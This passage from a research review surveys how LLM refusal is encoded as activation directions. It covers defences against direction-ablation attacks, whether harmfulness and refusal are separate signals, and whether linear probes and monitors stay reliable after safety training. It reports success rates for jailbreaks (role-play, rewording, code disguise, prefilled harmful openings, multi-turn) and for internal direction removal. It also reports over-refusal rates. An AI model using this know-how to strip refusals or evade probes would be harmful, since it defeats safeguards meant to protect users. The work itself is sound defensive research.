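The extra refusal data explains only a small part of the improved resistance to ablation in Llama 3 and Mistral, but about two-thirds of it in Gemma. Two sample answers from Llama 3, both generated with the direction removed, hint at what else changed. The original model opened with a chatty remark and then gave harmful instructions, while the ReFAT version opened with a similar remark and then refused. The direction may still have influenced the tone of the opening while something else produced the refusal, but two examples aren't enough to establish that.

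### Random removal in DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. They compute one refusal direction r before training, keep it fixed, and remove it at random places in the model:

> h′ = h − Q · M · r(r·h)

Q is drawn once per layer and is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. M follows the same rule but is drawn separately for each token position. At p = 0.5, each activation therefore loses its component along r a quarter of the time. Later layers can restore the direction, so the model trains on many cases where its refusal signal is only partly removed.

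Some training examples also include the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to refuse from there:

> loss = −0.2 · log P(refusal | harmful request + start of harmful answer) − 0.8 · log P(good reply | request)

A good reply refuses a harmful request or helpfully answers a harmless one. When Xie and colleagues left the harmful openings out of training, Llama 3 still resisted ablation, but attacks that wrote the start of its reply succeeded 83.7% of the time. The openings and the random removal of the refusal direction thus protect against different attacks.

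Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% on average across Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, but it was much less effective in some cases. On Mistral, an attack that poses harmful requests as programming tasks still succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% before training.

### Two readings of the trained model

Both methods make refusal survive the loss of one direction, but the training objective doesn't determine what replaces that direction. The model could learn several signals that can each trigger refusal, so that no single direction explains it. Or refusal could move to a new direction, perhaps a stronger one, that repeating the extraction would find. An auditor could track a single new direction more easily than several signals.

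Only some forms of redundancy protect refusal against ablation. Suppose harmless requests sit at (0, 0), and equal numbers of fraud and weapons requests sit at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The model refuses if either coordinate exceeds 0.5. The difference of means is (1, 1), and removing that direction moves the fraud requests to (1, −1) and the weapons requests to (−1, 1), so the model still refuses both. If instead every harmful request sits at (2, 2), the coordinates hold two copies of one signal. Removing the same direction erases both copies and moves every request to (0, 0), so the model stops refusing. Refusal survives the removal only if the signals within one layer differ between requests, or if later layers rebuild them in another direction.

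The most direct test is to remove the original model's refusal direction and, separately, a direction extracted from the trained model. If training has moved refusal to a new direction, only the second removal should disable it. Xie and colleagues tried both removals, as Abbas and colleagues had done for latent adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

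| Model | Original direction removed | Own direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training | 70.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, standard | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary refusal training | 20.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 7B, standard | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 7B, ordinary refusal training | 75.6 | 77.5 |
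| Gemma 7B, DeepRefusal | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In Llama 2, refusal moved at least partly to a new direction, since removing the old direction had no effect and removing the new one disabled over a third of refusals. Ordinary refusal training also moved it, so the move doesn't require training with the direction removed. In Llama 3 and Gemma, removing either direction didn't disable refusal after DeepRefusal, which fits redundancy better than relocation. Xie and colleagues don't report the effect of removing the new direction in Mistral.

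They also varied the removal probability p on Llama 3 to choose the best setting. The results may be the most informative in the paper, but it doesn't discuss what they imply about relocation. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests, many of which sound harmful.

| p | Original direction removed | Own direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
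| 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At p = 0.3, removing the old direction had lost most of its effect, but removing a freshly extracted one still disabled most refusals, as relocation predicts. At 0.5 and above, removing the fresh direction also stopped working. Both readings may therefore be right at different strengths of training. Refusal may first move to a new direction, then stop depending on any single direction that this extraction method can find.

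### Other reasons for surviving ablation

A model that refuses almost everything would also keep refusing after ablation, even if it had no redundant signals for harm. At p = 1, the model refused about half of the harmless test requests. At p = 0.5, the rate was only 8.5 percentage points higher than with no removal, so indiscriminate refusal probably isn't the main explanation at that setting.

It may matter more for other defences. In Coalson and Hong's tests, a Llama 3 model trained to refuse after harmful openings gave harmful answers only 2% of the time with its difference-of-means direction removed. But it answered 26% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 98% for the standard model and 70% for a DeepRefusal version.

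Extracting the refusal direction can also fail. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the standard selection procedure found no acceptable refusal direction in five of twelve models that had only ordinary training, until the researchers dropped one of its filters. If extraction fails after ReFAT or DeepRefusal, that is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless the same procedure works on a matched model.

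Gradient descent sometimes finds a direction whose removal disables more refusals than removing the difference of means does. When Coalson and Hong tested DeepRefusal on Llama 3, the model gave harmful answers 16% of the time with the difference of means removed, and 37.5% of the time with a direction found by gradient descent removed. On Llama 2 the figures were 1% and 2.5%, whereas Xie and colleagues got 36.9% with that model's own direction. The two papers' results therefore conflict on which of the models still has a direction whose removal disables many refusals.

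Results for latent adversarial training vary just as much. When latent-trained Llama 3 has its own refusal direction removed, Yu and colleagues report harmful answers 45% of the time, Coalson and Hong 51.5%, and Xie and colleagues 91%. Differences in how the direction was extracted, the test requests and the automated judge could all contribute, so comparisons within one paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

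### The direction that would not stay still

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. They found the recomputed direction "very unstable", and it often failed their requirements that adding it cause refusals and removing it prevent them. A Llama 3 model trained this way gave harmful answers 69.3% of the time with the original direction removed and 75.8% with the trained model's own direction removed. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. ReFAT's reported success therefore still needs to be replicated.

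The instability might indicate how training changes refusal. If refusal moves whenever training removes its current direction, the next estimate should point somewhere new. If the model instead comes to represent refusal redundantly, the difference of means might stop capturing it, and the estimate would fail even if it barely moved. Xie and colleagues don't report the angles between successive estimates, so their remark doesn't distinguish these cases.

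Small samples alone probably don't explain it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, found much the same as *AnchorRep*. In an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, directions from five sets of only 11 harmful and 11 harmless requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.939. Estimates could be noisier in a model whose refusal is changing, but a researcher could check by computing several directions from different prompts at the same training step. ReFAT already computes a direction every four steps, so recording how the direction rotates would take almost no extra computation.

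### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong's own defence is the closest direct test of redundancy. They train the model in ten rounds. Each round uses gradient descent to find a direction that disables refusal, then trains the model to refuse with that direction and all the earlier ones removed. For comparison, they train another Llama 3 model with only the newest direction removed in each round, so it can use the earlier ones again.

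They then removed the ten directions cumulatively from each finished model. In the comparison model, harmful answers rose steadily from 0% to 97%. Its refusal had spread over several directions, but these ten accounted for nearly all of it. In the model trained without any of the earlier directions, harmful answers rose to only 1%.

Training against one direction at a time can therefore produce a model whose refusal looks redundant, because it still refuses after a researcher removes one direction, but which stops refusing after the researcher removes ten. ReFAT might produce the same result, although it updates its direction far more often and uses the difference of means. Nobody seems to have run this cumulative test on a ReFAT or DeepRefusal model.

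The stronger method makes refusal harder to explain with directions. The last five directions it found were barely active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had started to use nonlinear mechanisms. But refusal still depended partly on single directions, because a new gradient search on the finished Llama 3 model found another direction whose removal raised harmful answers to 17%.

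This training may interfere less with monitoring than with ablation. In the trained model, the first five directions were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones, and text attacks reduced their activity by 10–58%. In standard models, attacks reduced activity along the main refusal direction by up to 83%. A monitor that tracks several directions might therefore work better on this model than on a standard one, but Coalson and Hong didn't build one, so they have no false-alarm rate to report.

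### Size, angle and spread

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report the size of the refusal direction after training or its angle to the original direction. Both are simple to measure. Nguyen and colleagues divided the length of the difference of means by the average activation length at each layer, so that models with different activation scales could be compared. They also computed the cosine similarity between directions from differently trained versions of a model. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions from imitation training and preference training had a similarity of about 0.8 in the middle layers, falling to 0.72 in later ones.

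The same measurements on ReFAT and DeepRefusal would help if they included a control model trained on the same data with nothing removed. Ordinary training also rotates the refusal direction, so a large angle alone would prove little. A larger normalised size and a working fresh direction would together support the idea of a new, stronger refusal signal. The stable rank that Labunets used would show whether the differences between harmful and harmless activations had spread out. Researchers would still need cumulative removal to find which of those differences the model uses to refuse.

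### Keeping or scoring the old geometry

Work on later fine-tuning has produced another suitable measure. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, compare the original refusal cone with one extracted after fine-tuning. For a single direction, their drift measure reduces to:

> drift = 1 − |cosine similarity of the old and new directions|

A similarity of 0.6 gives a drift of 0.4. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, drift rose along with attack success, and harmful requests activated the original cone less.

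RefusalGuard tries to prevent this. It freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its activations, with a penalty on the part of each edit that lies in the space spanned by the original cone:

> loss = task loss + λ · ‖part of the edit inside the refusal space‖²

After training on the ten examples, RefusalGuard left attack success at 1–2% on three benchmarks, compared with 69–75% for a common fine-tuning method. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with the common method. Asif and Amiri compared RefusalGuard with other methods such as circuit breakers, but they applied it only to ordinary instruction-tuned models, not to models trained with ReFAT, DeepRefusal or latent adversarial training. If refusal in those models no longer depends on one small space, protecting that space might not be enough.

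RAS, the refusal alignment score, also relies on the original geometry. For each new version of a model, Huang and colleagues average the cosine similarity between its activations on harmful requests and the refusal directions of a reference model. They calibrate the drop d from the reference using models with known attack success rates, then convert it to a score:

> RAS = 100 / (1 + exp(5 · (d − 0.75)))

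A version with no drop scores about 98, and one with d = 1 scores about 22. Across 18 held-out versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the score correlated at 0.934 with the percentage of harmful requests that failed. The model lists include a few safety-tuned versions whose training the paper doesn't describe, but none identified as trained with ReFAT, DeepRefusal or latent attacks.

If training moves refusal to a direction that the reference model lacks, RAS could give a false alarm about a model that refuses reliably. One Gemma version in the calibration set had lower alignment than the reference on direct harmful requests (−0.026 against 0.037) but also a lower attack success rate (7.6% against 23.0%). A DeepRefusal model could instead keep a high score, since its training doesn't penalise activity along the old direction. The score would then measure a signal that the model no longer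 needs in order to refuse.

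## Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals, and training that changes both

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two groups doesn't show whether the refusal direction represents a request's harmfulness or the model's decision to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions.

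An auditor would want to read both signals. If the harmfulness signal is high and the refusal signal is low, the model is about to comply with a request that it represents as harmful. If both are low on a harmful request, the model has failed to detect the harm. The answer may look the same in either case, but the first failure requires a better link between detecting harm and refusing, while the second requires better detection. A high refusal signal with a low harmfulness signal suggests that the model is refusing a request that it represents as harmless.

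### Tests that separate the two signals

A chat prompt ends with a few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. According to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post summarising the paper, models refuse harmful requests much less often when these tokens are removed, which suggests that refusal forms at those tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At both positions, the model has processed the entire request.

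Zhao and colleagues sorted requests into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it, then checked where the activations for the model's mistakes fell. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful requests lay closer to accepted harmless ones.

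The harmfulness direction is the difference of means at the end of the request, and the refusal direction is the difference of means at the end of the template. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them. This figure alone is weak evidence that the two signals are separate, because a model could represent the same property along different directions at different positions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives an example from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model. The model's harmfulness direction had a similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the prompt, but 0.98 with one from the same token, in a comparison where the two sets of example prompts largely overlapped.

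Zhao and colleagues also ran a stronger test, in which they changed the model's activations. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they designed a task where the two should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

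The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that only triggered refusals should have pushed the answer towards "No". The result for the refusal direction is less convincing. A commenter on the post pointed out that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. The reply was that the refusal direction seems to trigger whichever words express refusal in the context. If so, it could produce "No" whatever the model's judgement, and an unchanged "No" doesn't prove that the judgement stayed the same.

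The test also works better on some models than others. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but it reversed none when he matched the sizes of the added vectors and included random directions for comparison.

A single harmfulness direction may also miss some kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that directions from different attack methods had low cosine similarity but transferred moderately well between methods. Harmfulness and refusal were only weakly aligned in those conversations too.

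### Where the directions meet and part

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions throughout Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, their similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network and rose sharply only at layer 28.

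Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. This seems to conflict with *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), in which Yin, Han and Li found that the middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 still had substantial activation along the refusal direction when attacks succeeded. The attacks suppressed certain early attention heads, while other heads in the middle layers kept contributing. However, Yin and colleagues took the Llama 3 direction from layer 12, where Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions closest in the related Llama 3.1. The signal that Yin and colleagues measured along the refusal direction may therefore have been mostly harmfulness, which would resolve the conflict.

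### Registering harm while writing it

Chua and colleagues also looked for both signals in the model's answers, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. They subtracted the activations for harmless answers from those for harmful answers to get a harmfulness direction, and the activations for harmful answers from those for refusals to get a refusal direction. They then compared successful attacks from three families at layer 27 of Llama 3.1.

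| What the attack does | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harmfulness signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a role to play | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewords the request | Lower than for harmless prompts | Active | High |
| Disguises the request as code | About as low as for harmless prompts | About as low as for harmless prompts | Moderate |

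Even when the model did not detect harm in a reworded request, it detected it while writing the answer, and a monitor that reads only the prompt would miss that later signal. The rewording attacks are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction controls refusal, because the model complied while that direction was active.

The phrase "registers harm" may overstate the finding. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the direction could partly track subjects such as weapons or hacking. Harmless answers on the same subjects would make a better comparison. Chua and colleagues also plotted each group at the answer token where its signal peaked, which makes the signal look stronger than an average across tokens would.

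In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied conversations that approach a harmful goal gradually. When the whole conversation was in context, Llama 3 8B represented the final harmful answer as closer to harmless text. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request, the representation of the same answer moved towards those of harmful text. They studied only five such conversations in depth, but the result suggests that how a model represents its own answer depends heavily on what came before it.

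### How HARC trains both signals

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, tries to make the two signals rise together, so that an attack has to suppress both. It isn't adversarial training, because it doesn't search for changes that make the model fail. Its loss on the prompt is:

> loss on a harmful request = max(0, m − harmfulness) + max(0, m − refusal)
>
> loss on a harmless request = max(0, harmfulness) + max(0, refusal)

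Here "harmfulness" is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, "refusal" is the matching figure at the end of the template, and m is a target. Suppose m is 0.3 and a harmful request scores 0.4 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal. The loss is 0 + 0.2, so training raises only the refusal signal. The same formulas apply to answers, using the directions from answers. The full loss is:

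> total = λ₁ · loss on prompts + λ₂ · loss on answers + λ₃ · drift on harmless conversations − λ₄ · log P(refusal | harmful request)

The drift term penalises the model for changing its word probabilities on harmless conversations, and it has the largest coefficient. Training adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

To choose the layers, Chua and colleagues multiply four numbers:

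> layer score = (1 − |similarity of harmfulness and refusal in prompts|) × (1 − |their similarity in answers|) × |similarity of the two harmfulness directions| × |similarity of the two refusal directions|

The score is high where harmfulness and refusal are separate but each keeps a similar direction in prompts and answers. Every 200 steps, the method recomputes each direction and averages it with the old one, giving the new direction 30% of the weight and the old one 70%. Xie and colleagues found that refusal directions were unstable when recomputed in the defence they developed, and averaging like this may be one way to stabilise them.

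After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more similar in the trained layers (25–28 in Llama and 21–24 in Qwen). In Llama the similarity peaked at layer 27 and stayed above its original level in layers 29–31, while earlier layers changed little. The loss rewards each signal separately, so it would be just as low if both were strong and their directions stayed at right angles. The similarity may have risen because the same weights process both positions, so a change that strengthens refusal at the end of the template also adds some at the end of the request.

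The table shows the average success rate of four attacks, and how often each model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeding | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests refused | Qwen 2.5 7B, attacks succeeding | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training, same data | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
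| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Attack success fell more than fourfold in both models. Ordinary refusal training achieved about four-fifths of that reduction in Llama and three-quarters in Qwen, so the coupling isn't responsible for most of it. HARC's clearer advantage is that its models refused far fewer harmless requests. But only HARC used the drift penalty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling.

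HARC helped least against harmful requests disguised as code, whose success rate fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama. The activations for these requests stayed close to those for harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues explain that the method can strengthen a harmfulness signal only where one already exists. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples. They didn't test attackers who knew how the method worked.

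### What coupling may cost an auditor

Chua and colleagues didn't test how easy the trained model was to audit, but one consequence seems likely. A coupled model is safer, but once an auditor has read one signal, the other adds little. How much it adds depends on the correlation between the two scores:

> share of the refusal score that the harmfulness score can't predict = 1 − correlation²

This share is 91% at a correlation of 0.3 and about 10% at 0.95. Chua and colleagues don't report correlations, but in their plots of the trained models' answers, all the harmful groups except the code-disguised one lie along a single diagonal, so the two scores rise and fall together.

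The most useful warning sign, high harmfulness with low refusal, should therefore become rare. Much of that is a safety gain, because the model now refuses in those cases. The attacks that still work would more often leave both signals low, so the auditor couldn't detect them from either one. The auditor could still try the layers before the trained ones, since those earlier layers changed little, or run the same text through a saved copy of the original model.

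Adversarial training might have a similar effect. A model trained with DeepRefusal or ReFAT could learn to refuse based on the harmfulness signal instead of the refusal direction. Nobody seems to have measured both signals before and after either method, or after latent adversarial training.

### Moving harmful states somewhere else

Circuit breakers take a different approach from HARC. Instead of strengthening the harmfulness signal, they move the model's activations away from the ones that lead to harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed the method as an alternative to adversarial training. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy with two losses:

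> rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of the new and original activations on harmful text)
>
> retain loss = distance between the new and original activations on harmless text

The rerouting loss reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. Its weight starts high and falls by half during training, while the weight of the retain loss rises from zero until the two are about equal. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues kept only the answers from the harmful examples, without the requests, so that the model's existing refusals wouldn't interfere. They also added refusals to the examples used for the retain loss.

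The loss doesn't determine whether a harmfulness direction from the original model still works after training. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is common to all text and the second measures harmfulness, so that a harmless text sits at (10, 0) and a harmful one at (10, 2). Moving the harmful activation to either (−1, 5) or (1, −5) makes it perpendicular to its original position. The first move raises the old harmfulness score from 2 to 5, while the second lowers it to −5. A monitor that kept the old direction and threshold could therefore become more sensitive to harm or miss it.

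A new direction computed from the trained model should easily separate harmful from harmless text, because training moved the representations of harmful text and kept those of harmless text in place. But the direction might mainly indicate that the circuit breaker has activated, which would make it less useful for finding harm that the breaker misses.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how harmful text scores on the original model's harmfulness direction after this training. In the closest comparison, which used whole activations, Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the start of a harmful answer and compared its activations with and without circuit breakers. The cosine similarity changed sharply starting at layer 10, the earlier of the two layers they had trained, and barely changed at layer 5. The activations also often became much larger in norm, which would make an old threshold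 even less reliable. They repeated this on Mistral 7B and with a few other prompts, so the comparison illustrates the effect but doesn't establish its usual size.

Bullwinkel and colleagues plotted two models' internal representations of harmful and harmless text in two dimensions. The groups separated clearly in the circuit-breaker model but only marginally in the original Llama 3. The plots used layer 20 for one model and layer 31 for the other, so the choice of layer could explain some of the difference. Harmful answers from the gradual conversations mostly overlapped with the harmless group, and automated attacks using such conversations still succeeded 54% of the time.

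Circuit breakers worked much better against single-message attacks. Zou and colleagues report that average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral. For an attack that edits refusal-related directions inside Llama 3, success fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. This shows that the model was harder to control through those directions, but an auditor might still be able to read them. The method was less effective on Qwen 2.5, where Chua and colleagues found that average attack success fell only from 63.2% to 50.9%.

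Zou and colleagues also tried detecting harmful states without changing them. They trained probes on the original models' activations and stopped the answer whenever a probe flagged a token. At about the same false-alarm rate as circuit breakers, the better probe reduced attack success on Llama 3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so this result overstates its robustness. Even so, probing gave most of the benefit and left the model's existing signals in place for an auditor to find.

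Other training can also rotate the harmfulness direction. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning rotated harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.58). A defence called SAFEHOLD reduced this to 20.4 degrees (about 0.94). Zhao and colleagues had reported that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. Both findings could be true if harmful and harmless requests stay separate inside the model while the direction between them rotates. Measuring this rotation in a circuit-breaker model would show whether an auditor needs a new direction.

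### From detecting harm to refusing

Finding separate directions for harmfulness and refusal leaves open how a model gets from detecting harm to refusing. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the attention heads that connect detection to refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using harmful requests and politically censored topics. He patched one head's activation at a time between matched sensitive and ordinary prompts.

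In each model, he found a middle-layer head, which he calls a gate, that seems to start the process. Later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen the push towards refusal. Disabling the gate weakened five of six amplifiers in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. In Qwen, the gate directly contributes less than 1% of the output signal, so a search for the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer would miss it.

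With Phi's gate disabled, however, human raters still counted 32 of 33 responses as refusals. Intervening on ten heads spread over several layers reduced this to 8 of 33. In Gemma, intervening on several groups of heads at once reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, according to an automated check. An auditor may be able to use the gate to find where routing begins, but wouldn't be able to reliably predict the model's answer from the gate alone.

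When Frank also wrote requests in a simple cipher, the detection signal fell by 88% in Phi and 70% in Gemma, and the gate's measured effect fell by about 99% in both. In Phi, the signal at the gate's layer was no higher than for harmless prompts. It rose above that level in later layers, perhaps too late for the gate to use. This could help explain attacks in which harm becomes visible only during the answer. Frank cautions that the later signal might come from processing the cipher rather than recognizing the request.

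To find out which information the refusal decision uses, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3-7B's activations between matched requests and measured how much of a full swap's effect each part reproduced. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Sixteen directions of broader moral content reproduced 24% of that effect, but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements. Refusal in OLMo seems to depend more on harm than on the model's wider moral knowledge, although the difference between refusal and judgement remains uncertain with 42 pairs of requests.

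In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, whereas the same edit barely changed OLMo's. An auditor who reads only Llama's harmfulness and refusal signals may therefore miss other information that affects whether it refuses.

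In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse or comply can also change after the prompt. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an analysis that made harmless requests look incriminating, GPT-OSS refused all seven. When the analysis excused harmful requests, it complied with six of ten. The samples are small, but they suggest that an auditor should measure both the harmfulness and refusal signals during the model's reasoning as well as at the end of the prompt.

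## Whether linear probes stay reliable after safety training

An auditor can use a linear probe to measure a harmfulness signal with little compute, and companies already use such probes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs them on tool outputs in many of its products to catch prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text the model will read. Each time a developer retrains the model, the auditor has to decide whether to keep the old probe, adjust it or train a new one.

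A probe can fail in three ways. It may stop ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, which lowers its AUROC. Its scores may all drift up or down, so that a fixed threshold flags too many prompts or too few. Or it may have only detected words that tend to appear in harmful prompts, rather than harm itself.

AUROC doesn't measure drift in a probe's scores. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.98, and an alarm set at 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. If retraining lowers every score by 1, the AUROC is still 0.98, but the alarm flags only 37% of harmful prompts. If retraining raises every score by 1, the alarm flags 9% of harmless prompts.

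### Looking for a direct test

The obvious experiment is to train the same kind of probe on a robust and a standard version of one language model, then compare how well the two probes detect a safety property such as harmfulness. No published study seems to have done this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

The closest match is a study of grammar, *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021). Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on four text-classification tasks, with and without embedding-space adversarial training. They then trained linear probes to recover grammatical information from the last layer. The probes did better on the adversarially trained models in all twelve comparisons. For the models trained on film reviews, for example, a probe for sentence structure scored 74.2 with adversarial training and 66.6 without it.

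The original BERT scored 79.3 on the same test, so adversarial training only reduced how much grammatical information the model lost while specialising. The robust models' word predictions also stayed closer to the original BERT's, which suggests that the probes did better because the robust models had changed less. The comparison somewhat favours the robust models, because Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the perturbation budget based on results from a related grammar test. They also found that the robust models' representations were harder to compress, whereas Elimadi found the opposite in GPT-2.

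For harmfulness, the nearest evidence comes from plots. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to refuse harmful requests while an attack subtracted part of the refusal signal from their activations. In the plots, harmless requests that sound harmful lay close to other harmless requests before training, but between the harmless and harmful groups afterwards. Harmful requests disguised by attacks overlapped with harmless ones before training and became easier to tell apart from them.

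If a harmfulness probe followed the same pattern, it would catch more disguised attacks but also flag more innocent requests that sound alarming. The models' behaviour changed in this way. The original Llama 3 8B refused 10% of such requests, and four versions with different kinds of latent adversarial training refused between 26% and 45%. The lowest figure is for Yi and colleagues' own method, which they report as 26.2% in one table and 36.2% in another.

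Their method also uses linear probes to reduce these refusals. At each layer, a probe detects requests that only sound harmful, and the method moves their activations towards those of ordinary harmless requests. The probes were nearly 90% accurate in all four models tested. This is close to a direct test, but without the same measurement on the original models, it doesn't show whether adversarial training made the requests easier or harder to classify. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* also relies on plots rather than probe scores. In those plots, harmful and harmless prompts looked less separable after latent adversarial training.

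### Moving a probe to a model's successor

Studies of other kinds of training show how much a model can change while a probe still works. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harmfulness probes on four base models, which had only learned to continue text, and applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

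The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share the same alarming words. For example, it pairs a safe question about how to kill a Python process with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data. He also measured the angle between each base model's safety direction (the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts) and its successor's.

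| Base model | AUROC on base | AUROC on distilled model | Rotation | AUROC on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The old probes ranked prompts about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the size of the rotation didn't predict how much their performance changed. The same was true on OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts, where the change in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) had already found that probes often transfer from base models to chat models, though its probes decoded information that a chat model refuses to give.

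Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated these controls by similar amounts, so a rotation of about 30 degrees seems to be a general effect of distillation rather than evidence that the training specifically changed how the model represents harm.

A little geometry explains why a large angle can have so little effect. If the noise is equal in all directions and the old probe loses accuracy only because the safety direction has turned, then:

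> separation kept = original separation × cos(angle)
>
> AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

Here the separation is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so a separation of 3 falls to about 2.5, which lowers the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.96.

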